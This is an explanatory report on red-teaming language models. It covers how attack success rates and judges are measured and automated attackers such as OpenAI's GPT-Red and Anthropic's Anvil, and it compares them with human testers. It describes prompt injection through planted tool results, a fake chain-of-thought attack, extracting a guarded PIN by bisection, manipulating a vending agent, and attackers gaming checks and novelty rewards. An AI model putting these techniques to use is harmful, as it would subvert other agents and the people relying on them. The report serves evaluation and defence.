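Attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things and the tests measure those things validly. Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy with medicine. If more patients are alive two years after a new treatment than three years after an old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better.

Similar attack success rates can measure different things. Gray Swan puts the chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons within one attempt at 5.7%. Franco reports 5.76% for Opus 4.8, but there a single "attempt" may be a search through many prompts, and the requests range from malware to copyright infringement. Even results on the same requests may not be comparable. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the HELM Safety leaderboard gives models the 400 requests from the HarmBench benchmark directly, whereas HarmBench's own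 evaluation wraps them in 16 kinds of attack and uses a different judge.

The requests used to test an attack may not even be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the requests labeled "harmful" in one widely cited comparison included asking for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. They considered only one of its ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such a list shows mainly that the models answer ordinary questions. Srivastava and colleagues similarly point out that testing a product such as a bank's chatbot with requests unrelated to banking can give a misleading success rate.

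Even with identical requests and attacks, a judge can make equally safe models look different. If *a* is the true success rate, then on average:

measured rate = (share of successes caught × *a*) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − *a*))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the judge's errors alone make attacks seem more successful on one model than on another. The true success rate is 50% on both, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first model, it catches 76% of successes and mislabels 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successes and mislabels 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%.

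Some researchers noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add gibberish to a request may also cause the target model to produce nonsense that some judges count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

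With those error rates, researchers can use the formula in reverse to correct a result. In the example with 100,000 attempts, this turns 5.85% back into 1%. But when successes are rare, a small mistake in an error rate can greatly change the corrected result. If the researchers thought the judge wrongly flagged 4% of failures instead of 5%, they would get 2.2%, more than twice the true rate.

None of this affects red teaming that only looks for examples of failures to repair.

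### Scoring the request and the answer separately

Scale AI, which tests models for developers and governments, has its graders give each conversation two scores, according to *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). They score the request before reading the answer, because knowing whether the answer was dangerous would sway their judgment of whether the request was malicious. Then they score the "capability uplift", meaning how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user given working code only has to direct it at a target, whereas one given an explanation of the attack still has to write the code.

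The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, because an attacker may ask for a tool in several harmless-looking pieces. They also disregard cover stories, such as a claim to be a penetration tester. Disregarding them makes scoring more consistent but doesn't solve the problem that Anthropic describes, since an honest tester and a criminal can send the same words.

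Separate scores make it easier to see what two graders disagree about, and they roughly match Wan and colleagues' distinction between complying and causing harm. Graders must still be able to tell whether code is dangerous. For coding agents, Oathout and colleagues recommend that security experts judge what the agent built.

Some evaluations also count refusals of legitimate requests as failures, which an attack success rate leaves out. A model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but would be useless. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones.

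### The cost of a reliable break

FAR.AI measures a price instead of a success rate, which is where the figures of under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. They collected 67 building blocks, such as personas, encodings and fake documents, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. They tried each attack on eight requests per field, dropped those that failed on more than half, and tested the rest on more requests.

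A simple estimate of the price is the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and tests candidates in turn:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate

They adjust this for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer chances than ten different tricks. The price depends heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, while the more elaborate estimate is $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

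Testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the published price of more than $14,000 comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, working ones are probably rarer than about 3 in 1,000, and finding one at that rate would cost an attacker roughly $14,000. The figure depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the defence, so twice as many failed attacks would have roughly doubled it.

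Requiring a jailbreak to work reliably guards against false alarms, because a judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of failures is very unlikely to do so on 54 of 72 requests. Missed successes are a bigger problem. With a judge that misses 23.6% of them, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% on average, barely enough to count. In biology, where the judge missed a third, it would score 67% and fail. The miss rate can't be that high for every attack, because the judge did pass ten biological jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3. Still, these misses weaken the evidence from random search, which found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four main models.

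The price covers only the fees for using the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. It doesn't account for attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which may work better on the strongest models. Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the answers were correct, so someone who spends $58 might get detailed instructions that don't work. Earlier research found that jailbroken models gave worse answers, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which the drop in quality disappears as models become more capable.

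## The argument for automation and how automated red teaming works

FAR.AI left the combining, sending and scoring of its attacks to software. The argument for automating this much of the work has four premises:

1. A language model has more possible failures than people can try.
2. A model can write useful attacks.
3. Software can judge cheaply whether an attack succeeded.
4. Developers can repair the failures they find this way.

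If all four premises are true, developers should automate the writing, sending and scoring of attacks. But the premises have to hold for the same kind of failure, so the argument can succeed for some harms and fail for others. For example, a model may write excellent questions about nerve agents, but if only a chemist can tell whether the answers would work, testing is limited by how many answers chemists can check instead of how many attacks testers can write.

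*GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its automated attacker, gives the need for training data as another reason to automate. Developers now train models on successful attacks, and OpenAI argues that human exercises cannot produce enough of them, or enough variety. Fifty good examples may be enough for a report on a model's weaknesses, but training can use thousands.

### The basic loop

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, first set out the method that most later work builds on. Their target was a DeepMind chatbot that ran on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and they used Gopher as the attacker too. The loop has four steps:

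1. The attacker model writes a question.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A classifier estimates the probability that the answer is offensive.
4. The attacker learns from that estimate and writes another question.

The simplest version uses a language model to write the questions without training it further. Perez and colleagues gave Gopher the start of a numbered list, headed "List of questions to ask someone", and had it continue until they had 500,000 different questions. The classifier marked 18,444 of the chatbot's replies as offensive, or 3.7%. Only about 2% of the questions were offensive, so an ordinary user could have received many of the same replies.

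They then tried three ways of learning from the successes. They showed the attacker some of its own successful questions as examples, trained it to imitate those questions, and used reinforcement learning with the classifier's scores in place of human ratings. The attacker's score was −ln(1 − *r*), where *r* is the classifier's probability that a reply is offensive. A reply with a 50% probability scored about 0.7, and one with 99% scored about 4.6.

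An attacker that pursues only this score can drift into odd text or settle on a single question. The training therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the way the original model writes. In the notation of later papers, the attacker tries to maximise:

average score − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(*x*)/π~0~(*x*)) over the attacker's questions, where π(*x*) is the probability that the trained attacker writes question *x* and π~0~(*x*) is the probability that the original model would. A question that the attacker now writes 100 times as often as the original model would contributes a term of ln 100, or about 4.6. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for drift.

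With the weakest penalty that Perez and colleagues tried, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and the attacker had learned to repeat that question. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

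Some of the failures suggested a fix. The chatbot kept telling a joke about dyslexic people, and Perez and colleagues found that joke 546 times in its training text. A developer could delete those copies before training the next model.

### Objections about scale, originality and judging

Even with software, testers can try only a negligible fraction of the 10^80 possible twenty-word prompts, whether they ask 50 questions or 500,000. Skilled testers also don't choose prompts at random. So perhaps red teams are short of good ideas rather than attempts.

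But some failures are rare or visible only across many replies. Among the 500,000 replies, Perez and colleagues found 1,709 that repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training text, or about one in 300. A human tester would have had to ask hundreds of questions to get one, and could not have recognised it without searching the training text. To test for bias, the software put thousands of group names into the same questions and compared the rates of offensive replies. The chatbot was ruder about white men than about many minorities, which a tester could not have established from a single conversation.

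A second worry is that a model learns to write from existing text, so it may only reproduce attacks that people have already thought of. Perez and colleagues accept that an attacker model inherits the biases of its training text and will neglect some topics. But an old attack is still useful if it works on a new model, and their attacker also went beyond the human adversaries. Of the 100 phrases in its questions that most often led to offensive replies, 35 appeared nowhere in what those people had written. The attacker also produced a lot of junk, such as including gnomes and people who like brunch in a list of groups that deserve equal respect.

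Automated judging is harder to defend. Judges make mistakes, as the last section described, and training makes those mistakes more damaging because the attacker earns a reward for every answer that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a very small attacker against a Llama 2 chat model that had given no toxic answers on a standard test. The attacker found 196 prompts whose answers a classifier marked as toxic. The published examples are strange. When asked what a child can do for a parent, the model replied that children cannot provide any kind of support, and the classifier gave this reply an 85% probability of being toxic. The reply was certainly a failure, but hardly the kind that concerns a developer worried about hate speech.

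One answer is to automate the attacks whose results a simple program can check, such as whether a secret number appears in the reply. Even these checks have loopholes. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on OpenAI's attacker, describes a test in which the target had to avoid emojis and symbols. An attacker model asked the target to reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as symbols.

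Simple checks also cover only some harms, and the usual alternative is a content-safety classifier. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, point out that these classifiers learn to detect harms like sexual content and hate speech, and are likely to miss malware or data theft. An attacker trained against one might learn only to make a model swear. So the researchers, who work at NVIDIA, stated each goal in plain language and had a large model write a rubric for judging whether it was achieved. They used the rubrics to train a small attacker, then tested it on goals not included in its training, using separate programs to detect success. The trained attacker did better on these new goals than the same model had before training.

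This makes judging cheap for more kinds of harm, but a chemist still has to check the answers about nerve agents.

### Why an attacker repeats itself

The "invisible" questions were a predictable result of the objective. Suppose an attacker can generate only four questions, and its original model generates each a quarter of the time. Question A gets a harmful answer 50% of the time, B and C 40% of the time, and D never. If a harmful answer scores 1 and any other answer 0, the best mix of questions depends on the penalty weight β as follows.

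| β | A | B | C | D | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 21% | 21% | 0.4% | 46% |
| 1 | 29% | 26% | 26% | 18% | 36% |

Without a penalty, the attacker should generate question A every time, although B and C are nearly as good and may exploit different weaknesses. A heavy penalty keeps B and C, but also D, which is useless. No value of β makes the attacker search for a fifth question, because the penalty only keeps it close to what the original model would have generated.

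Hong and colleagues added rewards for novelty. One rewards prompts whose wording differs from that of every earlier prompt, and another rewards differences in meaning, measured using embeddings. A third term rewards randomness. In the toy example, suppose an unused question earns a bonus of 0.3 that shrinks each time the attacker repeats it. After many repetitions, A is worth only 0.5, while B is worth 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the attacker moves to B, then to C, and then has a reason to try something new. D remains unattractive because it is worth only 0.3. But if the bonus were 0.6, D would be worth more than a heavily repeated A, and the attacker would waste time on new but harmless questions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to tune the weights on these rewards.

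Attackers trained to explore produced more varied prompts than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and succeeded at least as often. They succeeded more often against two models trained to follow instructions, probably because exploring led them to better attacks. Changing the penalty weight or sampling more randomly did not work as well.

However, an attacker can earn a novelty bonus without finding a new trick. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two recent methods of training prompt injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, both of which encourage variety to some degree. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker earned its bonus by changing capital letters or putting irrelevant text in front of the same trick. A reward based on embeddings has the same weakness, because irrelevant text changes the embedding too.

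He and colleagues therefore tried to reward new strategies rather than new wording. A language model describes in general terms how each successful attack diverts the target from its task. For instance, an attack may pretend that the task is already finished. Software condenses these descriptions into a list of basic strategies, and another model grades from 0 to 1 how fully the list explains each new attack. The bonus is:

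success × (1 − how fully the list explains the attack)

where success is 1 or 0. A reworded trick earns almost nothing because the list already explains it, and a novel attack that fails earns nothing at all. The list keeps its old entries, so the attacker can't profit by returning to a trick it used earlier. To compare the methods, He and colleagues measured how well each attacker's strategies explained a separate set of attacks. On one target, RL-Hammer's levelled off at about 0.2, while the new method reached about 0.6. Language models do both the describing and the grading here, so an attacker might eventually learn to fool them as well.

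Another possible remedy is to train the target at the same time, so that an overused attack stops working. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this in three runs that rewarded the attacker only for success. Variety, measured as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, fell to between 61% and 63% of its original level by the end of training. The attacker's success rate against the original, untrained target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, which alone would have suggested that the training was going very well. In two of the runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell, so a shorter experiment could have reached the opposite conclusion. The study used only one pair of small models and 26 requests.

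### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. It attacks other models mostly by prompt injection, and OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and the models it attacks (the defenders) improve against each other. Wallace and colleagues describe each round roughly as follows:

1. The software chooses a task, such as answering a question from a company's files, and a defender to carry it out.
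2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plant text, such as a web page or an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak a password.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises it. When it is satisfied or out of time, it submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
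5. The software plants the final attack and lets the defender continue its task from that point.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does what the goal required. The defender earns one if it resists and finishes the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rehearsal in step 3 makes a large difference. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising an attack based on the defender's replies, as human testers do, worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

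The validity checks exist because a simulated attacker can cheat. A real criminal may control the text of a web page, but not the search tool that fetches it. GPT-Red is therefore allowed to change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and sometimes must keep to a set format or length. Programs check some of these limits and language models check others. When the goal is a jailbreak, the checks also reject an attack that already contains the forbidden information and only asks for a translation, since the answer would tell the attacker nothing new. Wallace and colleagues consider the checks highly effective, but they base this on inspecting examples and give no error rate.

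In early experiments with a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as Tava's did. OpenAI addressed this by using many defenders with different weaknesses. When one early attacker trained against nine of them, the attacks that beat one defender did not always beat the others, which suggests it was probing each one separately. The paper doesn't measure variety the way Tava or He and colleagues do, so it is hard to say how much of the problem using many defenders solved.

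Some of the attacks were new to OpenAI. The best known is the fake chain of thought, in which the planted text imitates a model's private reasoning, so the defender treats the planted instructions as its own reasoning. Another research group discovered the same attack independently. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. It was also more successful than human contestants in scenarios from one of Gray Swan's contests, a result discussed in the next section.

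To train GPT-Red, OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent commercial models. A small company could not have paid for this training, even though each attack may cost very little. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use because a model this good at attacking would be valuable to criminals.

### Whether the training works only on known attacks

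OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, the largest test so far of whether developers can fix the weaknesses an automated attacker finds. But a model trained on a collection of attacks may learn to recognise only those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, notes that such training assumes resistance to a varied set of attacks will carry over to unseen ones. It reports that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, get past the defences it examined.

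Wallace and colleagues kept several kinds of material out of the training to test this. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each broad type of task, and all tasks in which an agent writes software. These are the main results from the paper and from OpenAI's announcement:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
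|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | Resisted more than 50% in every test, and 89% in the best |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Old attacks by human contestants, replayed | None succeeded |
| Fake chain of thought attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, typed as a user's message | 0.05% succeeded |

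OpenAI's announcement features the table's 0.05% figure, but the held-out tests better measure whether resistance carries over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks. In those tests, between a tenth and a half of the attacks still worked. Some of these may be scoring errors, since Wallace and colleagues say that noise keeps any model from a perfect score. Even so, some of the resistance did carry over, because a model that had only memorised its training attacks would not have done this well.

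It is less clear how well the improvement would hold against new attackers. The stronger attacks came from the same attacker as the weaker ones, and may have used the same strategies more skilfully. The human attacks came from different attackers, but they wrote them for other models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. The improvement on fake chains of thought shows that OpenAI could defend against a type of attack once it knew about it, which is useful but doesn't answer the objection. None of these tests had a new adversary, with ideas that GPT-Red lacks, spend a week attacking GPT-5.6.

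The British government's testers did something like that for jailbreaks and, as described earlier, kept finding universal ones. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because GPT-Red trained mostly on prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it was trained less on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages, and attacks using images. But the testers' findings do suggest that the training protects only against roughly the kinds of attack it covered.

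He and colleagues provide better evidence on why some training carries over, because they compared several attackers. They used each one to collect successful attacks on a small model, trained the model on that collection, and attacked it with three methods not used in the training. Two of the three revise their attacks in response to the model's behaviour. The last column shows the result for the most successful of the three.

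| Attacker used for training | Training tasks it broke | Attacks collected | Success of unseen attacks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33% | 4,282 | 27.5% |
| PISmith | 69% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| He and colleagues' method | 71% | 8,299 | 20% |

PISmith broke twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer and collected far more attacks, yet the model trained on its attacks was easier to break, probably because many of them were versions of the same few tricks. The percentages come from only 40 test cases. Attacks succeeded in 19 of them against the model trained on PISmith's attacks, 11 against the one trained on RL-Hammer's, and 8 against the one trained on the new method's. The gap between 11 and 8 could be chance, and collecting the most attacks may also have helped the new method. But it gave the best protection in all four comparisons that He and colleagues ran, which covered two models and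 two ways of training each.

They also changed how the model learns from the attacks. With both improvements, adaptive attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time on the three models they tested. The stronger attack had succeeded 92.5% of the time on one of these, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. But the models writing the attacks were small and had no instructions tailored to the new defence, so a determined expert might do better.

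A repair can also make a model less useful. A Llama model that He and colleagues tested completed 40% of ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. After they trained it to copy correct behaviour on attacks from RL-Hammer or PISmith, it completed only about 16%. Their own method avoided this loss, partly because it rewarded the model for finishing the user's task as well as for ignoring the attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's normal abilities did not decline either.

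The objection holds for narrow training, since a developer that collects ten thousand versions of one trick will mostly get a model that resists that trick. Training on varied attacks gives broader protection, but nobody has shown that it protects against a strategy unlike any in the collection. In addition to training, OpenAI used the universal jailbreaks that its automated searches found to improve the safeguards around GPT-5.6. Those safeguards may stop an attack that would work on the model itself.

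OpenAI hopes for a cycle in which each tougher model helps train a stronger attacker, which then toughens the next model. But the attackers and defenders are closely related. GPT-Red, for example, began as a copy of GPT-5.5. Perez and colleagues saw an advantage in using the same model on both sides, because the attacker is likely to ask about things the target has learned. The risk is that related models may also share blind spots, in which case the attacker would never try the attack that the others can't resist.

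### What the argument leaves to people

People still have to choose which harms to test for. Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker can pursue a goal that was absent from its training, but only after somebody has written the goal down. Models can suggest examples, and might even suggest goals, but whether a wrong dose matters more than a racist joke depends on what the developer owes its users. If the developer relies on a ready-made classifier, the classifier's makers have made that decision instead.

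The threat model also needs human judgement. OpenAI's staff decided that GPT-Red could change one tool result or a few files. Under that rule, it would never learn an attack that splits its instructions between two emails arriving on different days, although a criminal could use one. Someone who knows how people use the product and what attackers can reach has to notice when the simulation's rules have become unrealistic.

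Automation helps least with failures that nobody has defined. As Perez and colleagues point out, a classifier for hate speech won't detect misinformation. An automated judge looking for forbidden words would also have passed the conversations in which GPT-4o imitated a user's voice. Developers are more likely to catch such failures if people read a sample of the conversations the judge marked harmless, although this gives up some of the time that automation saved. Wallace and colleagues concede that people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red missed, and OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers.

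Finally, people have to be accountable for both the results and the testing itself. Software can measure whether a model resists 89% of the attacks in a test, but a person has to decide whether that is good enough for an agent that reads a stranger's email and has access to the user's bank account, and be available to explain the decision if it turns out badly. Somebody also had to give permission before GPT-Red could attack a working business, and OpenAI had to disclose the flaws afterwards so that they could be fixed.

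## People and automated systems compared on the same targets

OpenAI expects people to keep finding attacks that GPT-Red misses. Researchers can test this by having people and software attack the same target and comparing what they find. People did better in a well-known 2024 comparison, while software did better in the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026. But the two have rarely worked under the same conditions, so the scores mean little unless we know what each side could see, how many tries it had and who judged the results.

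### The comparisons of 2024 and 2025

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested several recent defences against which automated single-message attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time. Human red teamers, who could carry on a conversation, succeeded on more than 70% of the test requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They also recovered dangerous biological knowledge from models that had undergone "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove it. Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful jailbreaks, which average more than five messages each.

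That average may explain part of the gap, because a person who gets a vague answer can ask for one detail and then another, while a program limited to one message has to start again. The study compared people with software and conversations with single messages at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from each difference. It does show that the earlier tests made the defences look much stronger than they were.

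People and software also tended to find different attacks. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) describes automated attacks of the time as mostly token-level, meaning that software appended carefully chosen fragments of text to a request. People were better at finding ways of framing a request, such as fiction, that refusal training had overlooked. Programs later found framings too, such as GPT-Red's fake chain of thought.

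Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about software in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 messages from 1,674 users to 30 challenges on Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Automated attempts at a challenge succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Software did best on challenges that required systematic search. People working by hand were often about five times faster when they succeeded, especially on challenges that required creativity.

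Only 5.2% of users automated anything, and they chose to do so, which weakens the comparison. If skilled programmers solved 70% of challenges however they worked, everyone else solved 47%, and only the skilled programmers wrote scripts, the results would look much like Crucible's even if the scripts made no difference. An automated attempt on Crucible was also still a person's attempt, because someone had to understand the challenge and decide what the script should try.

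*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, gave both human and automated attackers more freedom to adapt. The researchers took 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and tuned automated attacks to each one. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a separate contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people attacked a selection of the defences and together broke every one. Automated attacks had therefore improved a great deal since the study by Li and colleagues, or at least researchers had stopped restricting them. But experts had studied each defence before choosing and adjusting the attack, so the automated results still depended heavily on human work. The contestants' results were also pooled, so a defence counted as broken even if only one person succeeded against it.

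### GPT-Red and the human contestants

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from Gray Swan's late 2025 contest on planted instructions. These scenarios were not part of GPT-Red's training. The researchers removed the human-written attack, had a model write a new one for the same place, and tried it on GPT-5.1.

The comparison included two automated attackers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without testing it first, it succeeded about as often as the human contestants. It did much better when it could test drafts on GPT-5.1 and revise them. GPT-Red, which could also test its drafts, succeeded most often and was well ahead of the people. It also beat GPT-5.5 when both had made the same number of test calls, though GPT-Red tended to make more of them.

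An ordinary commercial model could thus match the contestants without special training as an attacker. GPT-Red's lead over them is hard to interpret, however. The contest's published success rates count every attempt, including the failures a contestant learned from, whereas GPT-Red discards its failed drafts and submits only a final version. Even if its drafts were no better than a person's, and each had an independent 5% chance of working, GPT-Red would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that works among 20 drafts. If Wallace and colleagues counted the human attempts as the contest did, this difference in counting explains some of GPT-Red's lead.

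In addition to the target's reply, the test tool can return verdicts from judge models and the probability that the target assigned to each fragment of its answer. Those probabilities can guide an attacker much as the classifiers' scores guided Anthropic's government testers. The contestants also had 13 models to attack and prizes to win, so few of them can have concentrated on GPT-5.1.

GPT-Red has advantages when the goal is fixed and software can check the result. In one exercise, a target had instructions to keep the PIN 3207 secret. GPT-Red found it by dividing the possible numbers into groups, working out which group contained the PIN, and dividing that group again. With ten groups at a time, this takes four rounds for a four-digit PIN. A person could do the same but would be less likely to keep it up across hundreds of targets. In another test, which included no people, GPT-Red and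 GPT-5.5 each worked through ten data theft tasks. They made similar progress on the easier ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept going.

Wallace and colleagues caution that their result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people in general. The experiment could not test whether people find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses, because the contest's organisers had already chosen the situation, the place for the planted text and the harmful action. GPT-Red only had to find the wording.

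### Anvil and the biological weapons bounties

Anthropic compared the kinds of attack that each side found as well as how often they worked. It had set a public goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal red-teaming system whose combined findings would be more substantial than those of its bug bounties. On 19 October 2026, it announced that it had done so. It described the system, called Anvil, in a longer post in November. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西, dates that post to 13 November, Beijing time, and describes it in detail.

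OpenAI used a very large amount of computing power to train GPT-Red to attack, while Anvil relies mainly on what Anthropic's model Claude can already do. Researchers give Anvil a forbidden question or task and may suggest starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several messages or asking in a foreign language. Anvil then launches several independent Claude agents at once. Each agent sends the target a message, reads the reply, and revises its approach, looking for wording that gets past the safety classifiers. Agents that run on stronger Claude models generally succeed more often.

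The human results come from bounties that Anthropic ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on eight questions. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one question and weaker jailbreaks for three others.

Anthropic gave Anvil the same eight questions and ran it against three generations of the classifiers that protect its products, giving 24 pairings of question and classifier. For each pairing, it compared Anvil's best jailbreak with the best one that people had submitted. Anvil's was more severe in 23 pairings and equally severe in the other. Anvil needed 24 to 48 hours.

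Luck is unlikely to explain Anvil's results. If the two sides were equally good, Anvil's chance of winning all 23 pairings that weren't tied would be (1/2)^23, or about one in eight million. The pairings are not fully independent, since each question appears three times and a trick that beats one classifier may also beat its successor. But Anvil won each of the eight questions at least twice, and even if we count each question only once, the chance of winning all eight is (1/2)^8, or 0.4%.

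The difference in speed may be smaller in working hours than in calendar time. The participants' 430 hours over seven weeks come to about 61 hours a week in total, roughly the work of one and a half full-time employees. Nine agents running side by side for 48 hours would use about the same number of hours. Calendar time still matters to a developer with a release date, who can start more agents but cannot easily recruit more biologists. The number of requests is a better basis for comparing skill, and Anvil also did better on that basis. According to 智东西, its jailbreaks were more severe on average than people's after the same number of requests.

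Anthropic also looked for universal jailbreaks. It compared the best two of the few candidates people had submitted in the latest bounty with three that Anvil had found. Anvil's were more severe, both on average and in the worst case. This is consistent with the main result but adds little to it, because the comparison covered only five jailbreaks.

### Strategies that only one side found

To decide whether it could do without the people, a developer needs to know whether they found anything that Anvil missed, which severity doesn't show. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude samples of the attack records from both sides. Claude described the methods and grouped them into 54 strategies.

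| Who used the strategy | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 |
| Only people | 18 |
| Only Anvil | 6 |

People used 48 of the strategies on Anthropic's list and Anvil used 36. A third of the list came only from people and a ninth only from Anvil.

Anvil's attacks had a higher average score than people's on 21 of the 30 strategies that both used. The six strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. By this measure, the strategies Anvil missed were mostly weaker, but the scores depend on the attacker as well as the strategy. Since Anvil usually did better than people with the same strategy, some of the 18 might prove more dangerous if Anvil used them. Anthropic could test this by giving them to Anvil as starting points.

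The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many strategies neither side found. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later make a second catch. If half the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contains about half of all the fish.

Here the people's 48 strategies are the marked fish. Anvil used 30 of them, or 62.5%. If it found the same share of all the strategies that exist, its 36 are 62.5% of the total:

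total ≈ 36 / (30 / 48) = 48 × 36 / 30 = 57.6

That makes about 58 strategies, of which the two sides had found 54. Only about four would remain.

This should not reassure a developer, because the calculation assumes that whether people find a strategy has no bearing on whether Anvil finds it. But some strategies are obvious to everyone and others occur to almost nobody. Suppose there are really 100 strategies, half obvious and half obscure, and each side has an 80% chance of finding any given obvious one and a 10% chance of finding any given obscure one.

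| | Obvious | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies that exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by people | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Found by software | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Found by both | 32 | 0.5 | 32.5 |

The estimate is then 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62, when the true number is 100. The two sides overlap heavily on the obvious strategies, which makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. A strategy that neither side could ever think of has no effect on the figures.

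People and Anvil could have missed the same strategies for several reasons. Claude learned from text that people wrote, which presumably includes many published jailbreaks. Anthropic's researchers could suggest opening strategies, and would naturally suggest ones they knew. Both sides also attacked the same classifiers with the same eight questions. Sampling the records adds to the problem, because a sample could easily miss a strategy that either side used only once or twice.

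The estimate could also be too high, because Claude may have described the same trick differently in the two sets of records and so listed one strategy as two, one for each side. If five of the six strategies listed only for Anvil matched five of the 18 listed only for people, the overlap would rise to 35 and the estimate would fall to 48 × 36 / 35, or about 49. Shared blind spots are probably the larger problem, since they could hide any number of strategies, while this error can involve at most six.

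### The cyberattack tests

In the biological tests, the target only had to give dangerous information, but the cyberattack tests required it to carry out an attack in a simulated environment without setting off the classifiers. Anthropic used four sets of tasks, two of them internal. One of the others, ExploitBench V8, has 41 tasks based on old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The target has to exploit a flaw to run arbitrary code.

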